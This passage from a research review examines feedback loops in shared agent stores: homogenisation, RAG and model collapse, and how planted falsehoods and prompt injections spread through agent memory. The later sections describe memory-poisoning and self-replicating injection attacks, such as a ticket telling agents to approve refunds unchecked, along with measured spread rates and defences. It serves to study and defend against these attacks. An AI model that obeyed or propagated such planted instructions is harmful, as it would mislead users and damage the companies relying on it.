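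The close match is less impressive because the agents had no memory and received the same prompts in the simulation as in the measurements. Agents in a company have different instructions and histories. Baumann and Starnini's prompt also told the agents to maximise engagement, which rewards popularity, and the posts were opinions that an agent could not check. The method may apply to a shared store better than the numbers do.

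### One summary or several

In some stores, a single agent merges all the agents' findings into a summary that they all read. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar arrangement, in which an AI system learns from a population's beliefs and the population then learns from the system. It builds on the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly replace their estimate of a number with a weighted average of other people's estimates.

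Each person i starts with one independent, unbiased signal about the number, and no more evidence arrives later. With p_i(t) as the person's estimate at time t and a(t) as the AI system's output, the equations are

p_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) Σ_j T_ij p_j(t) + β_i a(t)

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ_i α_i p_i(t)

Person i gives weight T_ij to person j and weight β_i to the AI system. The training weights α_i determine how much each person's estimate counts in the system's output. When ρ is low, the system updates quickly, following current estimates and largely discarding its earlier output.

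Everyone eventually reaches the same estimate. Since the signals are equally good, the ideal estimate is their simple average, but the group usually misses it because some people's signals reach others by more routes and so count for more. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, note that one justification for averaging neighbours' current beliefs is that people treat those beliefs as a complete summary of the evidence behind them. This assumption introduces double counting into the model.

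For example, suppose 100 sales agents and 50 support agents estimate how long deliveries take, and links within each group are ten times as likely as links between groups. The sales agents' original evidence should get 67 percent of the weight in the final estimate. Without a summary, it gets 78 percent, because the larger group keeps hearing its own views. The company then adds a summary that gives the sales agents two-thirds of the training weight, matching their share of the agents. The table shows what the equations predict for two patterns of use.

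| Summary | Everyone gives it 20 percent weight | Sales gives it 5 percent, support 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 78 |
| Fast (ρ = 0.1) | 72 | 85 |
| Slow (ρ = 0.99) | 67 | 68 |

The fast summary helps if all the agents use it equally, but it does harm if the support agents rely on it and the sales agents mostly ignore it. The sales agents then keep reinforcing each other's views, the summary shifts toward those views, and the support agents follow the summary. The slow summary works well in both cases because it still largely reflects the evidence the agents had before they influenced one another.

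Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two groups of unequal size. They ask whether any training weights would improve on having no AI system across a range of segregation between the groups and every pattern of reliance on the system. A range of weights would do so above a certain value of ρ, but essentially none would below it. The test is demanding because the designer has to choose the weights without knowing who will use the system. A fast summary can still help a particular company, as it does in the first column of the table.

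Giving the smaller group extra weight only sometimes improves learning. When both groups rely on the system lightly and equally, the extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but makes learning worse when segregation is very low or very high.

Local aggregators do better in the model. Two groups each have first-hand evidence about a different subject. Each subject has its own AI system, which learns only from the informed group, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this arrangement improves learning on both subjects compared with having no AI system, however fast the systems update. Replacing the two systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject, because the same training weights can't favour the informed group on both.

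The model gives the local systems a large advantage by assuming that the designer knows which group is informed. A company sometimes does know this. For instance, it could build its page on refund terms only from the legal team's records, and its page on delivery times only from the warehouse's. But if the warehouse's records were wrong, the delivery page would repeat the error.

Acemoglu and colleagues mainly have retraining in mind, but their second equation also describes a summary page that an agent keeps rewriting. Such a page can change within minutes, so it may well be at the fast end of the range. The averaging suits estimates such as delivery times better than a choice between 14 and 30 days, where a compromise of 22 days would be wrong whichever figure is correct. The assumption that no new evidence arrives holds for agents that only reread one another's pages, but not for agents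 that can open the terms of sale.

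## Loss of variety in retrieval loops and in model training

A store whose records all give the same answer has no variety, but it may still be accurate. The shop's pages could all give the refund period correctly as 30 days, or all give it wrongly as 14. Other questions, such as which laptop to buy, have several reasonable answers, and a reader who sees only one of them is worse off even if that answer is good. Researchers use "collapse" for losses of both variety and accuracy, but many of their experiments measure only variety.

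### Three simulations of RAG collapse

Druck and Smith tested what happens when a model answers questions from articles it wrote itself, which they call self-authored references. In most of their simulations, the model eventually gave essentially the same answer every time, without being retrained. They call this RAG collapse.

Each simulation began with at least five web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question in January 2026. In each round, a model answered the question ten times from the references in its context. It then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, under instructions not to change the answer. The three designs used these articles differently:

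- Replace All: new articles take the place of every reference after each round, for 10 rounds.
- Replace One: one article takes the place of one original page in each round, for 20 rounds. By round 10, the model is reading only its own work.
- Search: the original pages stay in a pool, one article joins them in each round, and a search picks the ten best-matching chunks, for up to 30 rounds.

Entity questions asked for things to compare, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. Druck and Smith counted an entity question as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named exactly the same things. Editorial questions asked for advice, such as how to improve a personal brand. They counted an editorial question as collapsed when GPT-5.2 compared ten pairs of answers and classified every pair as paraphrases.

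Of 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, 79.6 percent ended in collapse. The table shows the percentage of questions that were collapsed in the first and last rounds. In the first round, the model had not yet seen any of its own articles.

| Design | Model | Entity questions, first → last | Editorial questions, first → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3 → 88 | 30 → 91 |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3 → 88 | 21 → 95 |
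| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 → 80 | 7 → 69 |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 → 92 | 11 → 98 |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2 → 77 | 32 → 75 |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 7 → 74 | 8 → 83 |

About two-thirds of the simulations used the Search design, and 75 percent of those ended in collapse. The 75 percent rate is the more useful figure for a real system, because the original pages stayed available and the articles competed with them. Simulations with Gemini collapsed least often, but most of the confidence intervals overlapped, and Gemini and Claude started from different pages than the GPT models.

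When the researchers added no self-authored references, the answers didn't collapse and varied only as much as expected from random sampling. They give no figures for this control. The low first-round collapse rates for entity questions support this result, but up to 32 percent of editorial questions met the definition of collapse from the start.

One of the entity questions asked for the best current streamers on Twitch, a live video site. GPT-5.2 named Kai Cenat in all ten of its first answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc was in all ten, while Ninja, a frequent choice at first, had disappeared. In nine separate runs of this question, different sets of names survived.

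Chance therefore decided much of the outcome. Squeezie was in two of the ten answers, so an article based on one answer picked at random had an 80 percent chance of leaving Squeezie out. Even *Half-Life*, which was in all ten of the first answers about the best video games of all time, had disappeared from the answers by round ten of Replace All.

The model's answers also overstated the agreement among the references. Across ten references and ten answers, an entity generally appeared in more answers than references, and the number of answers levelled off once about five references named it. An entity named in half the references therefore appeared in about as many answers as one named in all of them, so a name that reached a few articles could soon become permanent.

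Replacing just one original reference with a self-authored one (Replace One) raised the share of collapsed entity questions from 3 to 22.8 percent. Replacing every reference (Replace All) raised it to 28.7 percent.

These results need some caution. Druck and Smith work at Graphite, a search-marketing firm with a commercial interest in how AI systems choose the brands they mention. Their simulations add no new human-written pages, although in reality people would keep publishing, and they didn't try prompts designed to prevent collapse. They also left out factual questions because models already tend to agree on those, so the study can't show whether a store would settle on a true answer or a false one. It is still good evidence that variety can disappear quickly.

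### Why the model relies on its own articles

To explain the effect of a single article, Druck and Smith looked at which references the model cited just after the first article was swapped in. It cited 7.4 percent of the human-written originals, 9.4 percent of the machine-written originals and 38.9 percent of the articles it had written itself. Machine authorship alone therefore made little difference. The original pages support this, since a detector classed about 40 percent of them as machine-written, yet few entity questions were collapsed at the start.

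GPT-5.2 cited its own articles more often than the originals even among references it rated highly. It rated every reference from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and its own articles scored higher on most of them, especially on answering the question directly. Quality may therefore explain some of the difference in citation rates. Among the 193 references with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited 38.2 percent of the self-authored ones and 13.3 percent of the originals. In a regression that controlled for all eight ratings, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to the citation rate (95 percent confidence interval 23 to 29), and machine authorship added nothing.

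Druck and Smith interpret this as self-preference, which earlier researchers had found in models that grade their own work. But they can't tell whether the model favoured its own style or a conclusion it would have reached anyway.

The shared conclusion seems at least as likely a reason as the style, because a self-authored article is also a summary of the pages beside it. A model that summarizes ten pages will find that an existing summary of them matches its own conclusions, whoever wrote it. The quality ratings don't control for this. A fairer test would add a summary of the same pages by a person or a different model. Druck and Smith plan to try one model's articles on another.

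If models favour their own style, a company could reduce the problem by using one model to write its pages and another to read them. This won't help much if models favour any good digest.

### Different models sharing one database

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, let three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral write to the same database. It began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies (7 positive, 7 neutral and 6 negative). At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the database and wrote one sentence about Bitcoin's future. The three sentences were then added to the database, so by the end about 90 percent of it was machine-written.

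At first, the Meta model predicted a stable price of around $30,000, the DeepSeek model cited adoption by companies such as PayPal and Tesla, and the Mistral model mentioned regulation and new digital currencies. By the last step, all three listed mainstream adoption, institutional integration, a growing user base, regulatory decisions, volatility and security concerns, in almost the same words. The researchers turned the answers into vectors and combined the distances between the three models' average vectors into one number, which fell from over 20 to about 5. Each model's own answers also became nearly identical to one another.

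Some of this convergence might have happened without any write-back. Each model always read half of the database, so it read 10 posts at the first step and about 100 near the end. Models that read more of the same collection tend to give more similar summaries of it. The experiment covered a single question and had no comparison run in which only people added posts. Wang and colleagues regard the convergence as neither good nor bad. The final sentences aren't obviously less accurate than the early ones, but they are vaguer and no longer mention the price.

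### How similar different models already are

A mixture of models can preserve variety only if the models differ to begin with. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and measured similarity by comparing the responses' vectors. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Responses from the same model averaged above 0.8 for 79 percent of requests. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

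These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because any two sensible responses to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They compared responses that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with between 20 and 32 percent of pairs scoring above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, about 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so some of the convergence is real.

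Nobody in this dispute has a good human baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the responses compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and human writers might also choose it often. The researchers tried to collect human responses, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

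The trend over time depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared whole responses across three years of model releases and found that variety had declined. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied 25 measures to models from five families. It found that the distance between different models' responses fell by 10 percent between 2024 and 2026 when comparing whole responses, but rose by 9.6 percent when matching individual sentences. Sentence matching agreed better with people's judgements of whether two responses meant the same thing.

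Qiu and colleagues found a clearer trend within each model. Of the 22 measures that changed significantly, 17 showed a model's responses to the same request becoming more alike. A company that relies on one model may therefore get less variety from newer releases, though using several models still adds some.

For factual questions, shared errors matter more than shared style. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from picking wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because the questions that good models still miss tend to have one especially tempting wrong answer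 or an error in the answer key.

Shared errors limit what a company can gain by having several models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

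Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. If their errors were equally large, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the squared error by only about 15 percent, compared with 67 percent for uncorrelated errors. The paper cites other research that gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. An event that surprises everyone also makes their errors look alike, so the comparison is rough.

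### Model collapse and the missing 2

Druck and Smith explain the loss of variety in training loops with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match those ten rolls. The new die can never roll a 2, and neither can any die based on its rolls.

In ten rolls of a die, the chance of missing the 2 is (5/6)¹⁰, or 16 percent, and the chance of missing at least one of the six faces is 73 percent. A thousand rolls would almost certainly include every face, but would still have a 37 percent chance of missing an event that happens on average once in a thousand rolls. Rare words and little-known facts can be missed in the same way when a model learns from a finite amount of text.

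One measure of variety is the probability that two rolls of a die show different faces, which is 83 percent for a fair die. If each new die is based on ten rolls of the previous one, this probability falls by a tenth on average with each generation, averaging 29 percent after ten generations and 4 percent after thirty. Eventually only one face is left, and which one it is depends on chance, as it did with the Twitch streamers.

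Real models have other sources of error. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three, following Shumailov and colleagues. The sample may miss things, the model may be unable to represent what is in the sample, and training may fail to find the best version of the model.

Shumailov and colleagues published the first prominent demonstration of model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. They trained several generations of a small language model, OPT-125m, each on its predecessor's output. Rare content disappeared first, and eventually the output no longer resembled the original data.

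*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment with models simple enough for their knowledge to be counted. Each model predicted the next word from the previous two, and the original text was Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The table shows the results after twelve generations. The last column gives the growth in perplexity on human text (higher is worse).

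| Training text for each generation | Rare words still in the training text (percent) | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20 | 7.7 |
| 10 percent new human text | 49 | 2.8 |
| 30 percent new human text | 75 | 1.6 |
| 50 percent new human text | 86 | 1.3 |
| All earlier text, including the original | 100 | 1.3 |

Le could predict the loss of rare words almost exactly from random sampling alone, so these models behaved much like the die. But OPT-125m still had 59 percent of its rare words after ten generations of training on its own output, compared with the 33 percent that sampling predicted. Le restarted it from its original weights in each generation, and those weights probably supplied words that the training text had lost.

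A model can lose variety and still be accurate. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained small models from scratch on logical expressions such as "not (True and False)", all of which were true. When each model learned only from the previous model's output, the share of true expressions fell by about 20 percent at first, but by the sixth generation every expression was true. By generation 39, the model wrote the same true expression every time.

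However, the gain in accuracy depended on the starting data, because the loop strengthened whatever was common in it. When Briesch and colleagues began with only false expressions, the output became entirely false. When they began with an equal mixture, two of five runs drifted towards true expressions, one drifted towards false ones, and two stayed balanced for the ten generations of the test.

### Accumulating or replacing the original data

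In the die example, each new die depends only on the latest ten rolls. Developers more often add new text to what they already have. Let V(t) be the expected variety after t batches of N rolls each. If each batch replaces the last,

V(t+1) = V(t) × (1 − 1/N)

If each die is instead based on all the rolls so far, including the first ten from the fair die,

V(t+1) = V(t) × (1 − 1/(N(t+1)²))

With ten rolls per batch, replacement eventually destroys all variety, while accumulation preserves about 94 percent of the variety in the first ten rolls, however many generations follow. With accumulation, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data, so its sampling errors matter less.

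Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied to the collapse results in 2024. As Wang and colleagues summarise the reply, keeping the data from all earlier generations prevents collapse. Le's results agree, although the perplexity figure is better evidence than the rare words, because accumulated training text always contains the original book and so can't lose any of its words.

Briesch and colleagues also tested a growing dataset, and variety still fell over 50 generations, by about 36 percent when they added no new real data and by about 11 percent when a quarter of the additions were real. They expect variety to reach zero eventually. The die suggests that it might level off instead, but they sampled from their models at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely outputs in every generation, a bias the die does not have. According to Wang and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues found that even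 a very small share of synthetic data can cause collapse unless that share shrinks towards zero.

The two sides partly mean different things by collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict, and argues that the popular story of looming catastrophe rests on a misreading of the evidence. *Context Collapse* (2026) explains several of these definitions. Under one, a model has collapsed if its error grows without limit, and under another, if its variety shrinks towards zero. A third requires only that extra data help the model less than they would if all the data were real. A model trained on accumulated data could count as collapsed under the third definition but not the first two.

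Researchers also disagree about whether to judge the average of many training runs or a single one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) favours the single run, since a developer can't afford to train a large model many times. The choice matters in the die example because, over many repetitions of the replacement experiment, each face comes up a sixth of the time on average, but almost every individual die ends up with only one face.

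*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model can train entirely on synthetic data from another model without collapsing, as long as the other model learns only from stable sources. The risk of collapse arises when the chain of training leads back to models with no stable source.

Checking synthetic data before training can also help. Le cites work by Feng and colleagues (2025) and Yi and colleagues (2026) in which verification limits or prevents collapse, although Yi and colleagues find that a verifier can raise a model only to the verifier's own level. The check has to draw on outside information. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5 percent of the rare words survived ten generations, compared with 57 percent when Le kept a random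 half.

As of late 2026, there is little doubt that variety disappears when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Keeping the original data and adding new human text both slow the loss a great deal. It remains unclear how much training on a mixture of real and synthetic data harms the largest models, because most of these experiments used very small models. Le's largest model had 125 million parameters.

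### How the two loops compare

The Search design in *RAG Collapse* suggests that, despite the accumulation result, keeping the original pages is not enough to make a shared store safe. Every original page stayed in the pool, but 75 percent of the simulations with this design still collapsed. Only a few chunks reached the model in each round, and both the search and the model favoured the self-authored ones. The retrieval loop is also faster than the training loop, because a busy store could go through several rounds in a day, while each round of training needs a new model.

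Both loops depend on people continuing to add what they find out for themselves, which AI systems may discourage. In Le's model, people can either find a fact themselves, at cost c, or ask an AI for free. A correct answer is worth 1. People switch to asking when the AI's accuracy exceeds 1 − c, but they then write less that is new, which makes later AIs less accurate. Accuracy therefore settles at 1 − c. If c is 0.3, the AI ends up right 70 percent of the time, and people are no better off than without it. If they can also check an answer at a cost of 0.05, accuracy settles at about 93 percent.

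Le hasn't tested this with real users, and the result that nobody gains holds only if everyone faces the same cost. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion for some kinds of work, but they assume that AI gets worse as more people use it.

Old data can preserve variety but reduce accuracy when the facts change. Le trained OPT-125m on statements about where 2,000 fictional people lived. In each generation, 30 percent of the text was new and 40 percent of the people moved to another city. Models that continued from their predecessors' weights gave an outdated city for 21 percent of the people. The figure was 8 percent for models that restarted from the original weights and at most 3 percent for models trained only on new text. If the shop changed its refund period from 30 days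 to 45, every page that said 30 would be out of date, even if it matched the original policy.

Developers can undo a training loop if they have kept an earlier model and the original data, but they must pay to train again. In a retrieval loop, removing the self-authored articles should restore the earlier variety. Druck and Smith didn't test this, and it would work only if people could find all the articles. Some would be hard to recognise. For example, a journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write an article, in their own words, about the films it listed. A detector of machine-written text would be unlikely to flag the article, but a model that retrieved it would still be reading ChatGPT's choices.

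## How planted content and instructions spread through a store

The loop that spreads honest mistakes can also spread text that someone planted on purpose. An attacker can plant text without access to the store if an agent with write access reads it in a support ticket, an email or a web page and saves some of it.

### Falsehoods and injections

Suppose a customer who bought a coat 60 days ago falsely writes in a support ticket that the shop allows refunds for 90 days. If the ticket agent copies this into the wiki, the wiki contains a planted falsehood, which later agents may believe. The ticket might instead contain an injection, such as an instruction for any agent that reads it to approve refunds without checking the purchase date. An agent may obey the instruction even if it knows the correct refund period, so correcting the figure in the wiki wouldn't help.

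Planted falsehoods are harder to screen out than planted instructions. A filter can look for commands in text that should contain only information, but a false refund period looks like any other statement about refunds. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Karunanidhi in which plain false statements passed the content screening. Giving less weight to untrusted sources could restore accuracy, but it could also exclude legitimate evidence from those sources.

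An injection can also become something like a falsehood when an agent saves it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misrepresents where a user wants invoices sent. Once the agent saves this as the user's preference, the record may no longer contain a command that a filter could detect.

Planted instructions may last longer than planted falsehoods. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted several kinds of text and checked whether they still affected a model ten turns later. Instructions and preferences still affected Llama 3.1 8B in all ten runs, while false facts affected it in none. GPT-4o-mini also corrected the false facts, but two Qwen models kept repeating them. At least one of these facts seems to have been about the capital of France, which the models already knew, so the result may not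 extend to falsehoods about things they don't know, such as a company's own rules.

### One exposure with lasting effects

If an agent without memory obeys a malicious email, it does so only in the session in which it reads the email. An agent with write access may save the email's instructions and find them again in later sessions, even after someone deletes the email. It may also trust the saved copy more than it trusted the email. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) notes that agents receive their memories as trusted context, so the effect lasts as long as the record. According to *Bad Memory* (2026), this trust is reasonable while users and their own agents write the memory files, but stops being reasonable once untrusted sources fill them.

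Yang and Bullwinkel's team measured the effect of a single exposure to planted text in five memory systems, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. They added the text to one tool result in the agent's first task, then gave it ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack. Each system went through 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks. The table's first column gives the percentage of sequences in which the system saved at least part of the text, and the other columns give percentages of later tasks. For the last column, a stronger model had revised the text to suit each memory system.

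| Memory system | Saved | Retrieved | Acted on | Acted on, revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 21 | 44 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 8 | 9 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 15 | 46 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 8 | 21 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 20 | 30 |

Four of the five systems nearly always saved the planted text, so the differences between them arose mostly after that step. Graphiti stores whole episodes but returns short facts extracted from them, and in one case the researchers inspected, those facts left out the planted text. When a search returned the text, the agent acted on it about a quarter of the time, though the rate was 14 percent with Mem0.

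An attack's success rate can be misleading if it counts only the cases in which a search returned the planted text. InjecMEM, one of the attacks that Lin and colleagues review, succeeded in 77 percent of those cases but 36 percent of all cases, which implies that the search returned the planted text less than half the time.

The memories in the table started empty, which helped the attacker. Yang and colleagues also tested memories that already held about 50 ordinary conversations, using a mixture of tasks from all four areas. The agent acted on the planted text less often, in at most 5 percent of later tasks and never with Letta. But with Memora, it did so at least once in 45 percent of the task sequences, because a long sequence gave the attacker many chances to succeed.

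The memory systems also copied the planted text into new or altered records. Depending on the system, between 18 and 40 percent of the searches that returned the text included at least one of these records. With the revised text, this rose to between 37 and 63 percent. The researchers had kept retrieved text out of the new records, so the copies didn't come from systems saving their own search results. A store that does save them would probably fill with copies faster.

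The user may not notice anything wrong. In *MemHarmBench* (2026), agents adopted a planted rule while completing the user's task normally in about 56 percent of the cases in which the rule could have applied. Conflicting cues about where the rule applied reduced this rate, but not to zero.

### Agents that never saw the source

With a shared store, one agent can read the malicious text and another can act on it. For example, a ticket agent saves a customer's claim that the refund window is 90 days to the company wiki, and months later a chat agent grants someone else a late refund. The chat agent may reject such a claim from a customer but accept it from the company's own wiki.

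In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran three older attacks on newer models, using teams of eight agents, three of which worked for the attacker. AgentPoison (2024) puts records directly into an agent's memory, while MINJA and MemoryGraft (both 2025) lead the agent to save misleading records itself. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the team succeeded, with and without the researchers' defence, also called MAPLE-Guard.

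| Attack | Model | No attack | Attack | Attack with MAPLE-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | Qwen3.5 122B | 88.5 | 46.7 | 89.5 |
| MINJA | Gemma 4 31B | 56.5 | 22.0 | 56.2 |
| MemoryGraft | Qwen3.5 122B | 64.5 | 54.0 | 74.3 |
| MemoryGraft | Gemma 4 31B | 34.2 | 38.2 | 42.3 |
| AgentPoison | Qwen3.5 122B | 99.0 | 42.5 | 99.8 |
| AgentPoison | Gemma 4 31B | 75.1 | 24.1 | 95.3 |

The "no attack" teams communicated through random links, while the other teams used three fixed layouts, so small differences between these columns mean little. But MINJA and AgentPoison clearly still work on these models, at least when the attacker controls three out of eight agents.

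The evidence on MemoryGraft is weaker. Xiong and colleagues report that without a defence, 68 percent of the honest Gemma agents' final answers were wrong and came after the agents had retrieved poisoned memory. But the Gemma team succeeded on only 34 percent of these tasks when nobody attacked it, so most of those answers would probably have been wrong anyway.

MAPLE-Guard checks a record when an agent writes it, when a search returns it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it. When these checks were removed one at a time in the MemoryGraft test, removing the check on moves into shared memory lowered the success rate the most, from 73.6 to 60.0 percent. In a version of the AgentPoison test with Gemma, the success rate was 88 percent with all the checks and 65 percent with search-result filtering alone.

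These results depend partly on information that a company rarely has. After each task, the guard received feedback from the benchmark's answer key on whether the team had been right, and adjusted its trust in the records the team had used. Without this feedback, the 88 percent fell to 68 percent.

Poisoned text should spread more easily through a shared memory than through separate ones, because one record in a shared store can reach every agent, while agents with separate memories have to pass the text along. *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two arrangements but tests only separate memories. The damage from removing MAPLE-Guard's check on shared memory is some indirect evidence that sharing matters. Running the same attack on the same agents with both arrangements would directly test how much sharing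 adds to the danger.

Shared records of past successes can also carry planted misinformation. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious team member helps the team reach a correct answer but leaves misinformation in the record of the work. The team then stores the misinformation as part of a success, which makes it more credible to later readers. Saving only successful work would not keep this record out, and auditing the records helped only partly.

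### A condition for spread

Whether planted text spreads through a store depends on how many new copies each copy produces. Call any record that contains the text, or a version of it, a carrying record. Then

new carrying records per carrying record = agents that retrieve it × chance of reproducing it × chance the output is stored

Suppose 40 agents retrieve each record containing the planted text, each agent has a 10 percent chance of reproducing the text, and the system stores half of their outputs. Each record then leads to an average of 40 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2 new ones, so a single planted record leads to about a thousand in the tenth generation. If a check stops 60 percent of these writes, each record leads to an average of only 0.8 new ones, and the text dies out after producing four copies on average.

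These figures are averages, so even at 2 the text has about a one in five chance of dying out by luck if the 40 agents act independently. Dying out means only that no new copies appear, and the existing records remain until someone removes them. The condition is based on the number of records that carry the planted text, so the text can spread even while its share of a faster-growing store shrinks.

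Several of these assumptions don't hold in real stores. For example, the figure of 40 agents doesn't specify how long the record stays in the store. If it stays twice as long and 80 agents retrieve it, the same check leaves 1.6 new records per carrying record, so the text spreads. But copies compete for the same readers. Ten pages about refunds don't attract ten times as many readers as one, so growth should slow as copies accumulate.

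*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured similar spread in simulated workplaces and households. Each person had an assistant with a private memory, and planted text could pass between assistants only in files that people shared. In groups of 30, each assistant affected early on passed the text to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This average fell below 1 as fewer unaffected assistants remained. By then, the text had reached 60 to 80 percent of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90 percent of those on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

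Transmission varied widely around the averages. Just over half of the affected assistants passed the text to nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69 percent of the transmissions. One file directly affected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Similarly, a few widely read pages in a wiki would probably account for much of the spread, so a company could check those first.

The main experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus* relied on an outside service, run by the attacker, that restored the planted text to its original wording. A company can block such a service by restricting which outside services its agents may contact. The spread figures therefore don't reliably predict spread in stores where agents have to reproduce the text themselves.

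The least realistic assumption may be that the check stops 60 percent of the copies of each planted text. A check that stops 60 percent of planted texts overall may catch every copy of some and no copy of others, and a text it always misses would still produce two new records for each record that contains it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier that examined memories before the assistant saved them caught every affected memory, but all of these came from one template. It also flagged 4 of 24 harmless notes that resembled instructions.

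Checks may work better if the checker hasn't read the planted text. Wang had models verify their own answers in a fresh context, which reduced contamination by 20 to 79 percent (median 36.5 percent). When models reflected on their answers in the original context, the effect ranged from a 45 percent reduction to a 14 percent increase. Without checks, contamination rose from 40 to 75 percent along a chain of four agents.

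### Text that asks to be copied

A planted falsehood about refunds spreads only when agents write about refunds. An injection can contain an instruction to copy it into whatever an agent writes, which makes it self-replicating. It can then enter records on any subject and reach agents that never search for information about refunds.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ideas could spread this way among six agents working on a shared coding project. One agent started with instructions to promote an idea, such as protecting whales or the supremacy of AI over people. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas generally spread more easily.

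A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Few ideas spread far when the first agent could contact only one other agent, because the second agent then had to pass the idea on. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

Text that agents have to rewrite also tends to become less effective. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-replicating attack on OpenClaw, a widely used system for running personal agents. The attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials across five models and passed through as many as five agents in a row. When it depended on agents reproducing its text, it weakened along the chain mainly because the agents reworded that text.

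Men and colleagues saw the same weakening in 2024 with Llama 3 8B, a small model that is now old. Their text was designed to rank highly in searches but lost this advantage by the third retelling. In a group of 100 agents, it misled agents on 32 percent of questions at its peak, while text that was also designed to make agents copy it exactly misled them on 85 percent.

Rewording offers less protection in a shared store, because the original record remains unchanged. In the MemoryDojo tests, searches that returned planted material included an original record at least 82 percent of the time. A later agent can therefore copy from the original, even if the other copies have become garbled.

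The best-known study of self-replicating text, Morris II, used email assistants that automatically stored incoming messages and retrieved them when writing new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an updated version of the study, which used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, the attack would keep growing only if each compromised assistant sent more than five such messages on average. The study showed that this kind of spread is possible, but didn't show that it had happened on public email systems. The newer studies test related attacks on other systems, so they don't show how today's email assistants would respond to this one.

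Self-replicating text can also arise without a human attacker designing it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 report in which OpenAI described injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. These injections emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, and OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools.

OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, completely stopped the attack that Zhang and colleagues tested. But none of the public OpenClaw configurations they examined had enabled the controls that would break the cycle.

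## What has been observed in public and company repositories

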